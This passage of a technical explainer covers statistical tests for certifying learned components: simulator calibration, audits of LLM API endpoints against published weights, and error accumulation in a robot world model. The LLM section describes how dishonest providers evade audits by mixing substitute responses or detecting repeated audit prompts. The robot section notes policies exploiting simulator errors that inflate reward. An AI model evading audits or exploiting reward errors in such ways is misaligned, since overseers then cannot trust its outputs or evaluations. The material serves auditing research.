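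3. Measure the distance between the comparison log and each of the other 20.
4. Count how many of those 20 distances are at least as large as the real one, add 1 and divide by 21. The result is the p-value.

If the real drop-offs follow the reference, the real log is interchangeable with the 20 imitations, so it has at most a 1 in 21 chance (4.8 per cent) of being farther from the comparison log than all of them. This bound holds for any distribution of pick-ups and any sample size. Chatterjee and colleagues also prove that, with at least 20 imitations, the test's power at the 5 per cent level approaches 1 for any fixed fault as the log grows.

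The distance is the squared MMD between the two drop-off distributions, averaged over pick-ups. Estimating it at one pick-up requires two drop-offs from each distribution, but the log has only one real drop-off per pick-up, so the method takes the second from nearby pick-ups. With ten neighbours for each of 12,000 trips, it evaluates 120,000 pairs instead of 72 million.

This test needs only draws from the reference, whereas the Stein test needs the slope of the reference's log density. A simulator is therefore enough if the tester can run it at every observed pick-up. The impossibility result does not apply here because it concerns logs in which the two sides have separate pick-ups. However, the p-value changes from run to run because the draws are random. Averaging over many draws makes the result more stable, but the level is then only approximate.

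### Testing predictions instead of inputs

Calibration is a weaker requirement than closeness at each input. A model is calibrated if, across all the trips for which it predicts the same distribution, the drop-offs follow that distribution. A network that ignored the pick-up and always predicted the citywide distribution of drop-offs would be calibrated but useless to a dispatcher.

Calibration testing is conditional testing that conditions on the prediction instead of the input, so the tester needs a kernel that compares whole predictions. *Fast and Scalable Score-Based Kernel Calibration Tests* (Glaser, Widmann and colleagues, 2023) compares the slopes of two predicted log densities at points drawn from a fixed normal distribution. An older test, based on the squared kernel calibration error (SKCE), requires averages over each predicted distribution. If the predicted densities are known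 only up to a constant factor, computing these averages can require slow sampling for every prediction.

On 100 simulated data sets per setting, the new test from Glaser and colleagues had a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent. Once it had 256 data points, it almost always rejected a model whose noise variance was wrong near one input point. The SKCE test had more power in smaller samples, in a setting where it could compute its averages exactly. When it had to approximate them with a poorly tuned sampler, its false-alarm rate became unreliable. The new test's running time still grows with the square of the number of data points, but it doesn't need to sample from each prediction.

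The nearest-neighbour method can also test calibration. Chatterjee and colleagues applied it to a network that tells birds from cats, using 500 imitation logs and 1,000 test images at a time. The test rejected the network in all 100 runs. After they adjusted the network's probabilities on separate data, it rejected in 5 to 7 per cent of runs, depending on the number of neighbours. For a network that tells cats from dogs, it still rejected in 13 to 15 per cent of runs after adjustment, which suggests that some miscalibration remained.

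### Closeness at every pick-up

A certificate has to limit false passes, and a valid level limits only false alarms. A taxi simulator could give each exact pick-up one fixed drop-off, drawn once from the reference, much as the cart simulator had one fixed next square per row. When no input recurs, this simulator can pass even though its TV distance from a continuous reference is 1 at every input.

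Running the simulator twice from the same point would expose the fault. With this query access, the tester can certify average closeness as for the transition table, by sampling repeatedly at randomly chosen inputs, even though there are now infinitely many possible inputs. The tester still cannot certify closeness at every input, because a fault can occupy a region too small for any test input to hit.

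To rule out such faults, the tester has to assume a limit on how fast the output distribution changes with the input. With a Gaussian kernel of width σ, moving every output by a distance d changes the MMD by at most d/σ. If σ is 1 km and moving the pick-up by 100 metres moves each possible drop-off by at most 100 metres, the MMD changes by at most 0.1.

Now suppose the simulator has six inputs: the two pick-up coordinates, the time of day, the day of the year, the temperature and the rainfall. Scale each to run from 0 to 1, and assume that changing all six by up to r changes the output distribution by an MMD of at most Lr, for both the simulator and the reference. Cut each input range into ten equal parts. This makes 10⁶, or a million, cells, and no point is more than 0.05 from the centre of its cell in any input. The tester samples the simulator at every centre. By the triangle inequality,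 the distance between simulator and reference at any point in a cell is at most

distance at the centre + 0.05L + 0.05L,

where one 0.05L is for the change in the simulator and the other for the change in the reference. With L = 1, the smoothness allowance is 0.1.

The distance at each centre also has a sampling error. The strict bound from McDiarmid's inequality, applied to all m cells at once with 95 per cent confidence, gives an error of at most

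(1 + √log(20m)) / √N

with N samples per cell. The table shows how many samples keep this error to 0.1, assuming that the tester can compute the reference side exactly.

| Inputs | Cells per side | Cells | Smoothness allowance, L = 1 | Samples per cell | Total samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 1,400 | 140,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 2,000 | 20 million |
| 6 | 10 | 1 million | 0.1 | 2,600 | 2.6 billion |
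| 6 | 100 | 1 trillion | 0.01 | 4,300 | 4.3 × 10¹⁵ |

The number of samples per cell barely changes, so nearly all the growth comes from the number of cells. Even with 2.6 billion samples, the certified MMD is the measured distance plus 0.2.

A tester who cannot choose the inputs and has a log of 12,000 trips can cover at most 1.2 per cent of a million cells. If all cells were equally likely, it would take about 14 million random trips to reach each one at least once. Real trips are concentrated in far fewer cells, so it would take more.

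The certificate holds only if L is large enough. An engineer can calculate L if the reference has a simple formula. Samples from the simulator can show that a proposed L is too small, but they cannot confirm that it is large enough, because a sudden change may lie between the test points. An engineer may be able to bound L from the network's weights, though the bound may be much larger than the rates of change seen in practice. If L doubles, the cells must be half as wide to keep the same allowance, so a grid over six inputs needs 64 times as many cells. The true map may also jump, for example where two neighbouring streets lead to different bridges. If the engineer knows where the jump is, they can place a cell boundary there.

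Restricting the certificate to a smaller range of inputs reduces the number of samples needed. If the system uses the simulator only in the middle half of each input range, covering that region takes one sixty-fourth as many cells of the same width, and each cell needs slightly fewer samples. The system then needs a way to recognise inputs outside the region, where the certificate does not apply.

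## A language model behind an API: comparison with published weights

A language model takes a text of almost any length and returns another text. Companies usually sell access to such models through an API, an interface that accepts a prompt and sends back a completion. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that define it, many providers can offer the same model. The published weights are then the reference model, and the component is a provider's endpoint, the service that answers requests for that model. This reference is a learned network rather than a short description, but a tester with suitable hardware can run it, draw samples from it and read its probabilities.

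Providers can save money by serving a model that differs from the reference. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, makes a model cheaper to run and slightly changes its output. Some sellers replace the model altogether. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a seller that charged the official price for GPT-5 while its responses had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a low-cost open model.

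### Prompts and completions as one distribution

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a two-sample test. In their main experiment, they fixed 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a 100-character passage from Wikipedia, and drew an average of ten completions per prompt from each side. Each prompt and its completion form one outcome of a joint distribution, much as an input and a next square did for the warehouse cart. Because the prompts repeat, the tester can compare completions of the same prompt.

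A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 50 tokens per completion and a vocabulary of 128,256, there are about 10²⁵⁷ possible outcomes, so exact repeats are rare. Gao and colleagues therefore used the MMD with a string kernel, which compares two texts. Their Hamming kernel counts the positions where two completions have the same token. If each word is one token, "the old bridge fell" and "the new bridge fell" match at three of four positions. Completions of different prompts have a similarity of 0.

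This test had a median power of 77.4 per cent at the 5 per cent significance level against quantized and watermarked versions of the models. A watermark biases the choice of tokens so that the provider can recognise its own text. Tests that count exact repeats did much worse, especially on long completions. The table shows how often the Hamming test rejected three versions of each model.

| Model | 4-bit version | 8-bit version | Genuine model |
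|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% | 6% |

The test was also weak at telling half precision (fp16, with 16 bits per weight) from full precision (fp32, with 32).

### Two acceptable references

Half precision is common practice, so an auditor would not want to flag a provider for using it. Gao and colleagues therefore test an endpoint separately against the full-precision and half-precision models, and flag it only if both tests reject.

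This rule needs no correction for running two tests. If the endpoint serves the half-precision model, the half-precision test rejects with probability at most α, the level of each test. Requiring the other test to reject as well can only make a false alarm less likely. The same argument works if the endpoint serves the full-precision model, and for any number of acceptable references. The two one-sided tests procedure relies on the same reasoning. Requiring both rejections lowers power, because a bad endpoint goes unflagged if it passes either test.

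An equivalence test with two references certifies an endpoint that is shown to be close to either one, so a bad endpoint has two chances to pass by luck. Each test must therefore run at level α/2 to keep the total chance of a wrong certificate at most α.

### Thirty-one endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints from nine providers, all serving versions of Meta's Llama models. They compared characters instead of tokens, because APIs often return plain text, and ran each test at the 1 per cent significance level. They repeated each test on ten samples and failed an endpoint if at least half of the repetitions rejected it. Each audit cost at most a dollar, and the cheapest endpoint cost less than two cents for all three sets of prompts.

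The audit flagged 11 endpoints. All four of Perplexity's failed on every set of prompts. On the Wikipedia prompts, the squared MMD between Perplexity's Llama-3 8B and the full-precision reference was 0.03, about the same as between Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. This is a large departure from the reference, but the test does not identify the cause. In the samples, Perplexity's completions appear less varied than they should have been. A different sampling setting could explain this as well as a different model could.

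A pass did not mean that the provider had left the model unchanged. Together, one of only two providers that disclosed optimisations affecting the output, said it used quantization, yet all four of its endpoints passed. (Liang is a co-founder of Together, which the paper discloses.)

### What the string kernel misses

The MMD with a Hamming kernel depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose that, for some prompt, the reference outputs "red stop" half the time and "green go" the other half, while a faulty endpoint outputs "red go" and "green stop" half the time each. Both produce "red" and "green" equally often at the first position, and "stop" and "go" equally often at the second. The MMD is therefore zero although the TV is 1, and the test cannot detect this fault with any number of samples.

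Real changes to a model usually affect individual positions too, which is why the test works as often as it does. But a small Hamming MMD bounds only the averages of functions that sum a separate score for each position. Whether a program runs correctly depends on how its tokens combine, so it is not such a function.

Gao and colleagues compared the MMD with differences in accuracy on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. A straight-line fit on the MMD accounted for about 39 per cent of the variation in the accuracy differences (R² = 0.392). Some pairs of endpoints had a large MMD but almost equal accuracy, often because both failed nearly every problem in different ways. A tester who needs to bound the loss of coding accuracy would do better to measure accuracy directly.

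The kernel can also exaggerate trivial differences. One extra character at the start of a completion shifts everything after it, so two otherwise identical texts may match at very few positions.

### What a pass means

As with any test of equality, a pass means only that the test detected no difference on the prompts it used. For Gemma-2 9B, the 4-bit version passes 88 per cent of the time and the genuine model 94 per cent, so a pass barely helps distinguish them. A pass is much stronger evidence against the 4-bit version of Llama-3 8B, which passes only 7 per cent of the time. Even then, it does not rule out other alternatives or bound the distance from the reference model.

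In an invented example, an audit estimates the squared MMD at 0.004, with a standard error of 0.006, and the endpoint passes a test of equality. For an equivalence test on the same data, the tester adds 1.645 standard errors to the estimate, which gives an upper bound of about 0.014. At the 5 per cent level, the tester can therefore certify the endpoint at a margin of 0.03, the gap between Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, but not at 0.01. As in the earlier kernel tests, the normal approximation is rough at such small distances.

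Neither test measures behaviour on other prompts. Three of the 11 flagged endpoints had passed on the Wikipedia prompts and failed only on coding or general instructions, where the completions were also five times as long. A change made for one purpose sometimes affects output on unrelated prompts. After Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B further on code, with a single pass through the data, the test detected the change on Wikipedia prompts with more than 50 per cent power. But a fault that depends on the prompt may not affect other prompts. If an endpoint gives faulty output on one prompt in 10,000, a random set of 25 prompts has a 0.25 per cent chance of including such a prompt.

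### Low power and honest disagreement

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested the method against providers who try to avoid detection. It detected 8-bit versions of smaller models less than 20 per cent of the time, usually at a rate close to the 5 per cent false-alarm rate. 8-bit versions of larger models were easier to detect, but a provider can mix genuine and substituted responses. When 20 per cent of responses came from the 8-bit model, the test did no better than chance.

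Mixing works so well because a substitute that supplies a share s of the responses moves the mean embedding only a fraction s of the way towards its own. The squared MMD is therefore s² times what it would be if the substitute supplied every response. At a share of 20 per cent, it is one twenty-fifth as large, and the test needs roughly 25 times as many samples. A provider can also recognise an audit that repeats the same 25 prompts and send those requests to the genuine model.

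Cai and colleagues also object that software differences can produce false results for honest providers, since the MMD between two deployments of the same model can be large even when the provider is reputable. Their example is Together, but its endpoints had passed the 2024 audit, so it is not a case of false accusation. They have stronger evidence from asking several services and a local copy of the same model for greedy completions, in which the model always picks the most probable token. Across 100 prompts, the outputs never matched exactly.

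A model behind an API and a local copy of the same weights can produce different text because of rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the processor, the software and how many requests the server is handling at once. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can reverse their ranking, and all the text after that point may then differ.

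In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) measured the effect of the inference engine, the software that runs a trained model, while keeping the weights, hardware and greedy decoding fixed. In an extreme case, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell 16.6 points, from 78.5 per cent with the reference software to 61.9 per cent with an engine called Ollama. With the other four engines, it scored between 73.5 and 78.3 per cent. A 30-billion-parameter model's score varied by only 0.09 points across all the engines. They attribute the differences partly to numerical drift and partly to default settings that users can correct.

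Engines running the same weights can differ this much, and the published weights don't specify which engines and settings an honest provider may use, so the auditor has to decide.

### Ranking each response

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, use the reference's probabilities to get more information from each request. Their test has four steps:

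1. Send an ordinary user's prompt to the endpoint once, and draw 100 responses to it from the reference.
2. Score every response. A token's rank is 1 if the reference considered it the most probable next token, 2 if the second most probable, and so on. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks.
3. Find where the endpoint's score falls among the reference's 100 scores, breaking ties at random.
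4. Repeat for 100 prompts and check whether the resulting positions are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

If the endpoint serves the reference model, its response is equally likely to fall at any rank among the reference's own responses. The taxi example used the same idea with its imitation logs. Each prompt appears only once and looks like normal traffic, so the audit is harder for the provider to detect.

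Zhu and colleagues measured power at every share of substituted responses from 0 to 100 per cent and averaged the results. Each test could make 100 requests to the endpoint.

| Substitute | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
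| Gemma-2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Neither test is much use against the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma, since a test that ignored the data and rejected 5 per cent of the time would score 0.05. Reducing each response to a single score can also hide differences, because two different sets of responses can have the same distribution of scores.

The rank test was less sensitive to formatting than the MMD test. One live endpoint for Mistral left out the space at the start of each response, and the MMD test rejected it every time. After the researchers restored the space, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21 per cent, close to the rank test's 19 per cent. Hardware still had some effect on both tests. When the genuine Llama model ran on a different type of processor from the reference, the rank test rejected it 9 per cent of the time and the MMD test 14 per cent, both above the intended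 5 per cent.

### Sharing the random seed

Much of the difficulty so far comes from random sampling, which makes even identical models produce different texts. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes most of this randomness by having the provider and the tester use the same random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random values.

Many inference engines choose a token by adding random noise to each token's score and picking the highest total. Suppose "wet" has a score of 2.0 and "icy" 1.5, and the seed gives noise of 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are 2.3 and 2.4, so the engine should write "icy". If the provider returned "wet", the gap is 0.1, which rounding might explain, though a gap of 5 would be much harder to explain. The tester feeds the provider's whole response through the reference model once, calculates the gap at every token and averages the gaps.

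For Llama 3.1 8B, an honest provider's tokens matched the tester's 99 per cent of the time across different processors and engines. The rate was 92 per cent for a 4-bit version and 76 per cent with the wrong seed. Even for the noisiest model in the study, a batch of about 300 tokens from the 4-bit version had a larger average gap than an honest provider's batch in more than 99.9 per cent of comparisons. Karvonen and colleagues report that subtler changes, such as 8-bit quantization, take a few thousand tokens to detect.

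The mismatch rate also gives an upper bound on the average TV between the two sides' next-token distributions. If two distributions differ by ε in TV, some event is more likely under one than the other by ε, so paired draws from them must differ at least that often, however they share their randomness. Suppose the tester chooses seeds at random and 200 of 10,000 tokens fail to match. By a version of Hoeffding's inequality that allows each token to depend on earlier ones, the average TV over the contexts in the audited responses is at most 0.02 + 0.012 = 0.032, with 95 per cent confidence. Over a 50-token completion, differences of 0.032 per token could add up to 1.6. TV cannot exceed 1, so this argument gives no useful bound for whole completions.

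Noise between runs of the genuine model remains a problem for some models. Running the genuine Qwen3-30B-A3B on an alternative inference engine lowered the match rate to 95 per cent. Leaving aside tokens that the reference's sampling filters excluded, the average gap was 0.06, larger than the 0.05 for a 4-bit version on the usual engine. Karvonen and colleagues left the alternative engine out of the honest group in their main analysis and say that users must decide whether such differences are acceptable.

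The method needs a provider that accepts seeds and uses a known sampling procedure. Without a seed, the tester can request greedy completions, which involve no randomness. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used greedy completions to check five public endpoints for Llama 3.1 8B, collecting about half a million tokens from each. Groq's scores were close to the reference, and Silicon Flow's were consistent with the 8-bit format it advertised. The other three diverged more, but two of them used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably accounts for much of the difference. A dishonest provider could pass this check by using the genuine model only for greedy requests.

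Stronger checks are possible if the provider cooperates further. If it also sends compressed values from inside the network, two tokens are enough to detect a 4-bit version of the model. Cai and colleagues favour secure hardware that attests which weights it is running. In their trial, this reduced throughput by less than 3 per cent when the server handled 64 requests at once, but it requires the customer to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

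### A wider set of honest endpoints

Most customers see only the returned text. Honest providers differ in rounding and in temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, and they may also penalise repeated words or add hidden instructions. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) extends the two-reference rule to between 16 and 19 acceptable configurations.

The test scores each response by how improbable it is under the reference model, compared with what is expected for text the model itself generates. It then finds the single temperature that best centres these scores on zero, which absorbs shifts common to all the responses, and counts the responses whose scores are still more than three standard deviations too high. Each acceptable configuration needs a threshold for this count that keeps its false-alarm rate at 5 per cent, and the test uses the highest of these. In the four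 settings tested, the threshold used was between 5 and 8 responses out of 200.

*API-TAIL* had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9 per cent on 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest. They based this classification on the providers' documentation and a short probe, so the 26 could include a provider that cheated discreetly. When 10 per cent of responses came from another model, the test had at least 69 per cent power with 200 requests in 13 of 16 settings. Adapted versions of the MMD and rank tests, calibrated on the same configurations, had no power against the main substitutes in short responses. But when responses were long, *API-TAIL* had at most 7 per cent power against one substitute, the previous release of the same model served from its developer's own platform, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them substituted.

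The list of acceptable configurations largely determines which endpoints the test flags. When the researchers removed the repetition penalties from the list, the test flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27 per cent of audits in one setting. With the full list, 79 per cent of audits of short responses and 99 per cent of audits of long ones still flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own instructions.

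*AgentProv* (2026) avoids the problem of added instructions by applying an MMD test to the model's choices of software tool instead of its text. These choices depend much less on the provider's instructions. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of different model versions in the paper's evaluation. However, a match on tool choices provides little information about the text, including any harm that hidden instructions do to it.

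*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates the share of responses that come from a substitute. When the provider only adjusted the temperature slightly, the estimate was 0.04. When the provider replaced the model completely, the estimate was 0.53, high enough to raise an alarm but far below the true share of 1. The method also distinguished endpoints that declared different precisions for the same model, almost perfectly for one model but poorly for another. The endpoints in each pair belonged to different providers, so precision may not have been the only difference.

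If a model's weights are secret, the tester has no independent reference to run. *KBF* (2026) fingerprints a model by the limits of its knowledge and records the fingerprint through a chosen provider's API. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) takes most of its reference responses from the developers' official APIs. A match shows only that a reseller's endpoint resembles what the official one was serving when the tester recorded the reference. If the developer later updates the model, an honest reseller may fail the test until the tester records a new reference.

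## A learned robot simulator: from one-step error to error over a long run

So far, most of the guarantees have covered a single use of a component. A simulator feeds each output back in as its next input, often for hundreds of steps, so small errors can accumulate. The Robotic World Model is one such simulator, a published neural network that simulates ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. At each step, the network takes the robot's recent states and joint commands and predicts its state a fiftieth of a second later. Engineers use it to train policies (rules for choosing the joint commands) in simulated runs of 100 steps, or two seconds of walking.

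### How errors combine

Suppose a process has two stages, f followed by g, and a learned version replaces them with f′ and g′. Let d be the worst-case TV between two stochastic maps. Then

d(f then g, f′ then g′) ≤ d(f, f′) + d(g, g′).

*Parametric Iteration in Resource Theories* (Di Giorgio, Sobocinski and Voorneveld, 2025) uses this rule to analyse cryptographic protocols. The rule can be proved by replacing one stage at a time. Swapping f for f′ moves the intermediate distribution by at most d(f, f′), and passing the old and new distributions through the same g cannot increase the TV between them. Swapping g for g′ then changes the output by at most d(g, g′) for each intermediate state. The overall output is a mixture over those states, and the TV between two mixtures with the same weights is at most the weighted average of the TVs between their components, so the overall output also changes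 by at most d(g, g′). *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) lists this bound on mixtures as a basic fact.

Engineers can apply such rules to a wiring diagram one box at a time. *Quantitative Monoidal Algebra* (2024) gives diagram rules for finite stochastic maps that suffice to prove the exact TV between any two of them.

If each of H steps is within ε of the reference, the rule gives a TV of at most Hε. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, improve on this by tracking the overlap of the two distributions, which is found by taking the smaller probability at each outcome and adding these up. For any two distributions, the overlap equals 1 minus the TV. For the road sensor on thin ice at dusk, the overlap is 0.64 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.94, and the TV is 0.06.

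If the simulator and the reference start in the same state, the overlap is 1. From any shared state, their next-state distributions overlap by at least 1 − ε, so each step preserves at least that fraction of the overlap. After H steps, at least (1 − ε)^H is left, and therefore

TV ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^H.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove the same bound for the whole sequence of observations. The bound therefore limits the error in the probability of any event that depends on those H steps, such as "the robot falls within 100 steps".

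With a one-step TV of 0.01, the bound after 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.63. Lowering the bound to 0.05 requires a one-step TV of about 0.0005, which is 20 times smaller. Because the number of samples grows with 1/ε², this takes about 400 times as many samples. For the all-rows certificate of the warehouse cart, that would be about 160 million samples per row instead of 400,000.

No better bound is possible without more information about the system. Suppose the real robot never falls, but the simulated one falls with probability 0.01 at each step and never gets up. After 100 steps, the simulated robot has fallen with probability 0.63.

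Many systems recover from errors, which limits how much error builds up. Suppose each further step under the reference shrinks the TV between any two distributions to at most 0.9 of its previous size. With a one-step TV of 0.01, the TV between the distributions of the current state never exceeds 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, however long the run. This bound applies to the state at any one moment, not to the whole path, so it does not limit the chance that the robot falls at some point during the run. Engineers can also let each probability in the reference vary within an interval and calculate the worst case for one property, which may be much less severe than the general bound.

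### Error in expected reward

Researchers often score a policy by its expected discounted reward, in which a reward earned t steps from now counts γᵗ times its face value, for some γ below 1. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the expected reward at step t differs between the simulator and reality by at most the TV between their states, which is at most tε. Adding up the discounted differences gives

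ε(γ + 2γ² + 3γ³ + …) = γε/(1 − γ)².

This is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 99. That is almost useless, because the largest possible total reward is 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The sum lets the error keep growing by ε at every step, even after it has passed 1, the largest possible TV. Using 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ in place of tε, Lobel and Parr obtain

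1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

which is about 50 for the same numbers. The falling robot attains this bound exactly if it earns a reward of 1 per step while upright. At ε = 0.0005, both formulas give about 5.

On the real robot, the policy that scores best in the simulator may score up to twice this amount below the best policy, because the simulator's score can be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the best one.

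### The states a policy reaches

These calculations assume a one-step TV of at most ε at every state. The additive bounds also hold for an average TV, but only if the average is over the states and actions that occur when the complete system runs with that policy. Zhu and colleagues, whose certificate covered every row of the cart's table, prove a version for known rewards, in which the error in a policy's predicted total reward is at most a sum of one-step TVs. Each TV is averaged over the states and actions that the policy actually reaches at that step, then scaled by how much the predicted future reward varies between states.

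As with the road sensor, an average error can be misleading if the test inputs come in a different mix from those met in use. If a simulator has a TV of 1 in one state out of 1,000 and is exact elsewhere, its average TV over test data that visit all states equally often is 0.001, which would imply a total error of at most 0.1 over 100 steps. But if a policy goes straight to the faulty state, the total error is 1.

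Training makes such visits likely, because it steers the policy towards states where the simulator's errors inflate the reward. The one-step bound must therefore also hold at states that the system reaches only because of the learned part. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, note that a model can be 99 per cent accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. They propose training the simulator against an adversary that seeks the policy whose real and simulated rewards differ most. In their continuous-control experiments, this reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that matter most to policies.

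Zhu and colleagues show that a simulator can be exact for everything a deployed policy does and still be wrong about an action the policy never takes, so collecting more data from that policy does not remove the problem.

### What the one-step check missed

The Robotic World Model shows how far a one-step check can mislead. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) rebuilt the model and confirmed that its outputs, losses and gradients exactly matched those of the released code. Singh then compared 101 trained simulators and 200 compressed copies with a recording of ten 20-second walks from a physics simulator. To test walking, Singh built a separate physics model of the robot and trained policies inside 33 learned simulators; no test used a real robot.

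A state consists of 45 numbers, such as joint angles and speeds. The audit averages the absolute errors in these numbers, after dividing each error by that number's standard deviation in the data. TV would be uninformative here, as it was for the satellite receiver's position errors, because it can be close to 1 even when very precise predictions have only tiny errors.

However, the composition rule does not hold for absolute errors, because applying another map can increase a difference in metres or degrees. The error over a long run therefore depends on whether the simulator amplifies or damps earlier errors, which a one-step check does not measure.

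The table compares training recipes and compression methods. Teacher forcing gives the network the true previous state at every training step, while the published recipe trains it on eight of its own predictions in a row. "Skill" is the improvement over a forecast that nothing will change.

| Measure | 1 step | 100 steps | 368 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error with teacher forcing, relative to the published recipe | 0.90 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
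| Error when training predicts one step, relative to eight | 0.86 | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| Skill kept after rounding weights to 8 bits | 99.7% | 97% | 95% |
| Skill kept after setting 30% of weights to zero | 90% | 39% | −41% |
| The same, after a short retraining | 102% | 102% | 104% |

Teacher forcing looks slightly better than the published recipe when judged one step ahead. At 368 steps, however, the published recipe was more accurate on all ten episodes, with each episode held out of training in turn. Over two seconds, in which the robot travelled 1.5 metres, simulators trained with teacher forcing misplaced it by 0.84 metres and those trained with the published recipe by 0.51 metres. Both did worse than assuming that the robot keeps its last measured velocity, which gave an error of 0.45 metres.

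To find out why the order reverses, Singh started two copies of each simulator from almost identical internal states, gave them the same commands and measured how quickly the gap between them grew or shrank. In simulators trained to predict one step, the gap grew at 0.61 per second, which multiplies a small error by about 3.4 over two seconds. In those trained on eight steps, it shrank at 0.43 per second, which reduces an error to about 42 per cent of its original size over the same time. The rate is useful for screening simulators but not for certifying them, because 15 of the 17 that did worse at 100 steps than a forecast of no change had a rate of zero or below.

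Compression by rounding to 8 bits was safe for the rebuilt simulators, but it tripled the 100-step error of the released model.

The released model uses the disagreement between its five output heads as its estimate of uncertainty. At 100 steps, the disagreement ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but understated their size. Only 4.6 per cent of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68 per cent for a calibrated estimate. Reaching 68 per cent would require multiplying the disagreement by 6.6 at one step and by 31 at 100 steps, so a correction fitted at one step would still leave the estimate almost five times too small at 100 steps. The heads share 89 per cent of their parameters, and the released code feeds all of them the same average prediction at each step, which keeps their predictions from diverging as much as real errors would grow.

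### Running a trusted policy inside the simulator

Lower prediction error did not reliably produce better policies. Singh fine-tuned the released model on data from the new physics model and tested 18 of the resulting copies. All 18 predicted the new physics better than the released model at one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed to walk. At the original learning rate, 20 fine-tuning steps were enough to cause this failure.

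Running a trusted policy inside the simulators worked better as a check. Singh used the walking policy that Robotic World Model had also released, which fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in Singh's physics model. The policy never fell in the released simulator. It fell in 39 per cent of episodes in a simulator that Singh had trained from scratch on six million transitions, even though that simulator predicted the physics more accurately at 1, 8 and 100 steps.

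Singh also used the check to rank the released model and its 18 fine-tuned copies by how well their policies walked. Two of the check's measures, how closely the trusted policy followed its speed commands and how much the heads disagreed, had rank correlations of about 0.8 with walking quality. One-step and eight-step errors ranked the simulators partly in reverse order.

The missing condition on visited states explains some of the failures. The recording contains no falls, and simulators trained on it almost never predicted one. Policies trained in three of these simulators fell in every episode of the physics test. During training, the failed policies reached simulated states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as the trusted policy did.

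The evidence for the trusted-policy check is limited. It comes from a secondary analysis, and Singh's preregistered main comparisons were inconclusive. All 19 simulators were derived from the released model, so the check may measure only how far each one has moved from the simulator that suits the trusted policy. A team building its first simulator may not have a trusted policy. The audit covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, and even the best policies trained in the first set of walking tests fell in 31 to 45 per cent of episodes.

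### Certifying a simulator for a policy's actions

Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, argue that engineers should certify a simulator for the actions that the policy under test selects. They call this action-conditioned fidelity. The simulators they discuss are networks that generate video of a drive and are used to test driving policies. Developers train these networks on logs of ordinary driving, which contain few late swerves or emergency stops. A policy under test may choose those actions anyway, and the network's response is then an unchecked extrapolation.

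They propose five levels of evidence. At the lowest, the video only looks realistic. The second requires the video to respond to the policy's commands. The third requires the developer to declare the conditions and length of run for which the responses are valid, and the simulator to reject inputs outside them. At the fourth, engineers can tell the simulator's failures from the policy's. The highest requires measurements showing that success in simulation predicts success on the road.

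They compared two driving simulators, Vista and Epona, to try out the lower levels. Vista scored better on a standard measure of video realism (151.3 against 159.4, where lower is better). But its videos showed the commanded manoeuvre only 33 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for Epona and 12.5 per cent by chance. Vista's average path stayed within half a lane's width of the commanded one for 1.6 seconds, and Epona's for 3.2 seconds.

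The comparison shows that a more realistic simulator does not always follow commands more closely, but with only two models it cannot show how often this happens. It also measures paths against the commands instead of against the motion of a real car, so it does not test whether either simulator predicts real driving correctly.

### Betting on real trials

A team can avoid adding up one-step errors by testing the policy on the real robot and counting each complete run as one trial. Real trials are expensive, so Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, use simulators to get more information from each one. Their method produces a confidence interval for the policy's average score, which must lie between 0 and 1:

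1. Give every candidate value μ for the average score a starting wealth of 1.
2. Before each real trial, combine the means and variances that the simulators predict, with more weight on simulators that fitted earlier trials well. Use the result to set a stake λ for each candidate.
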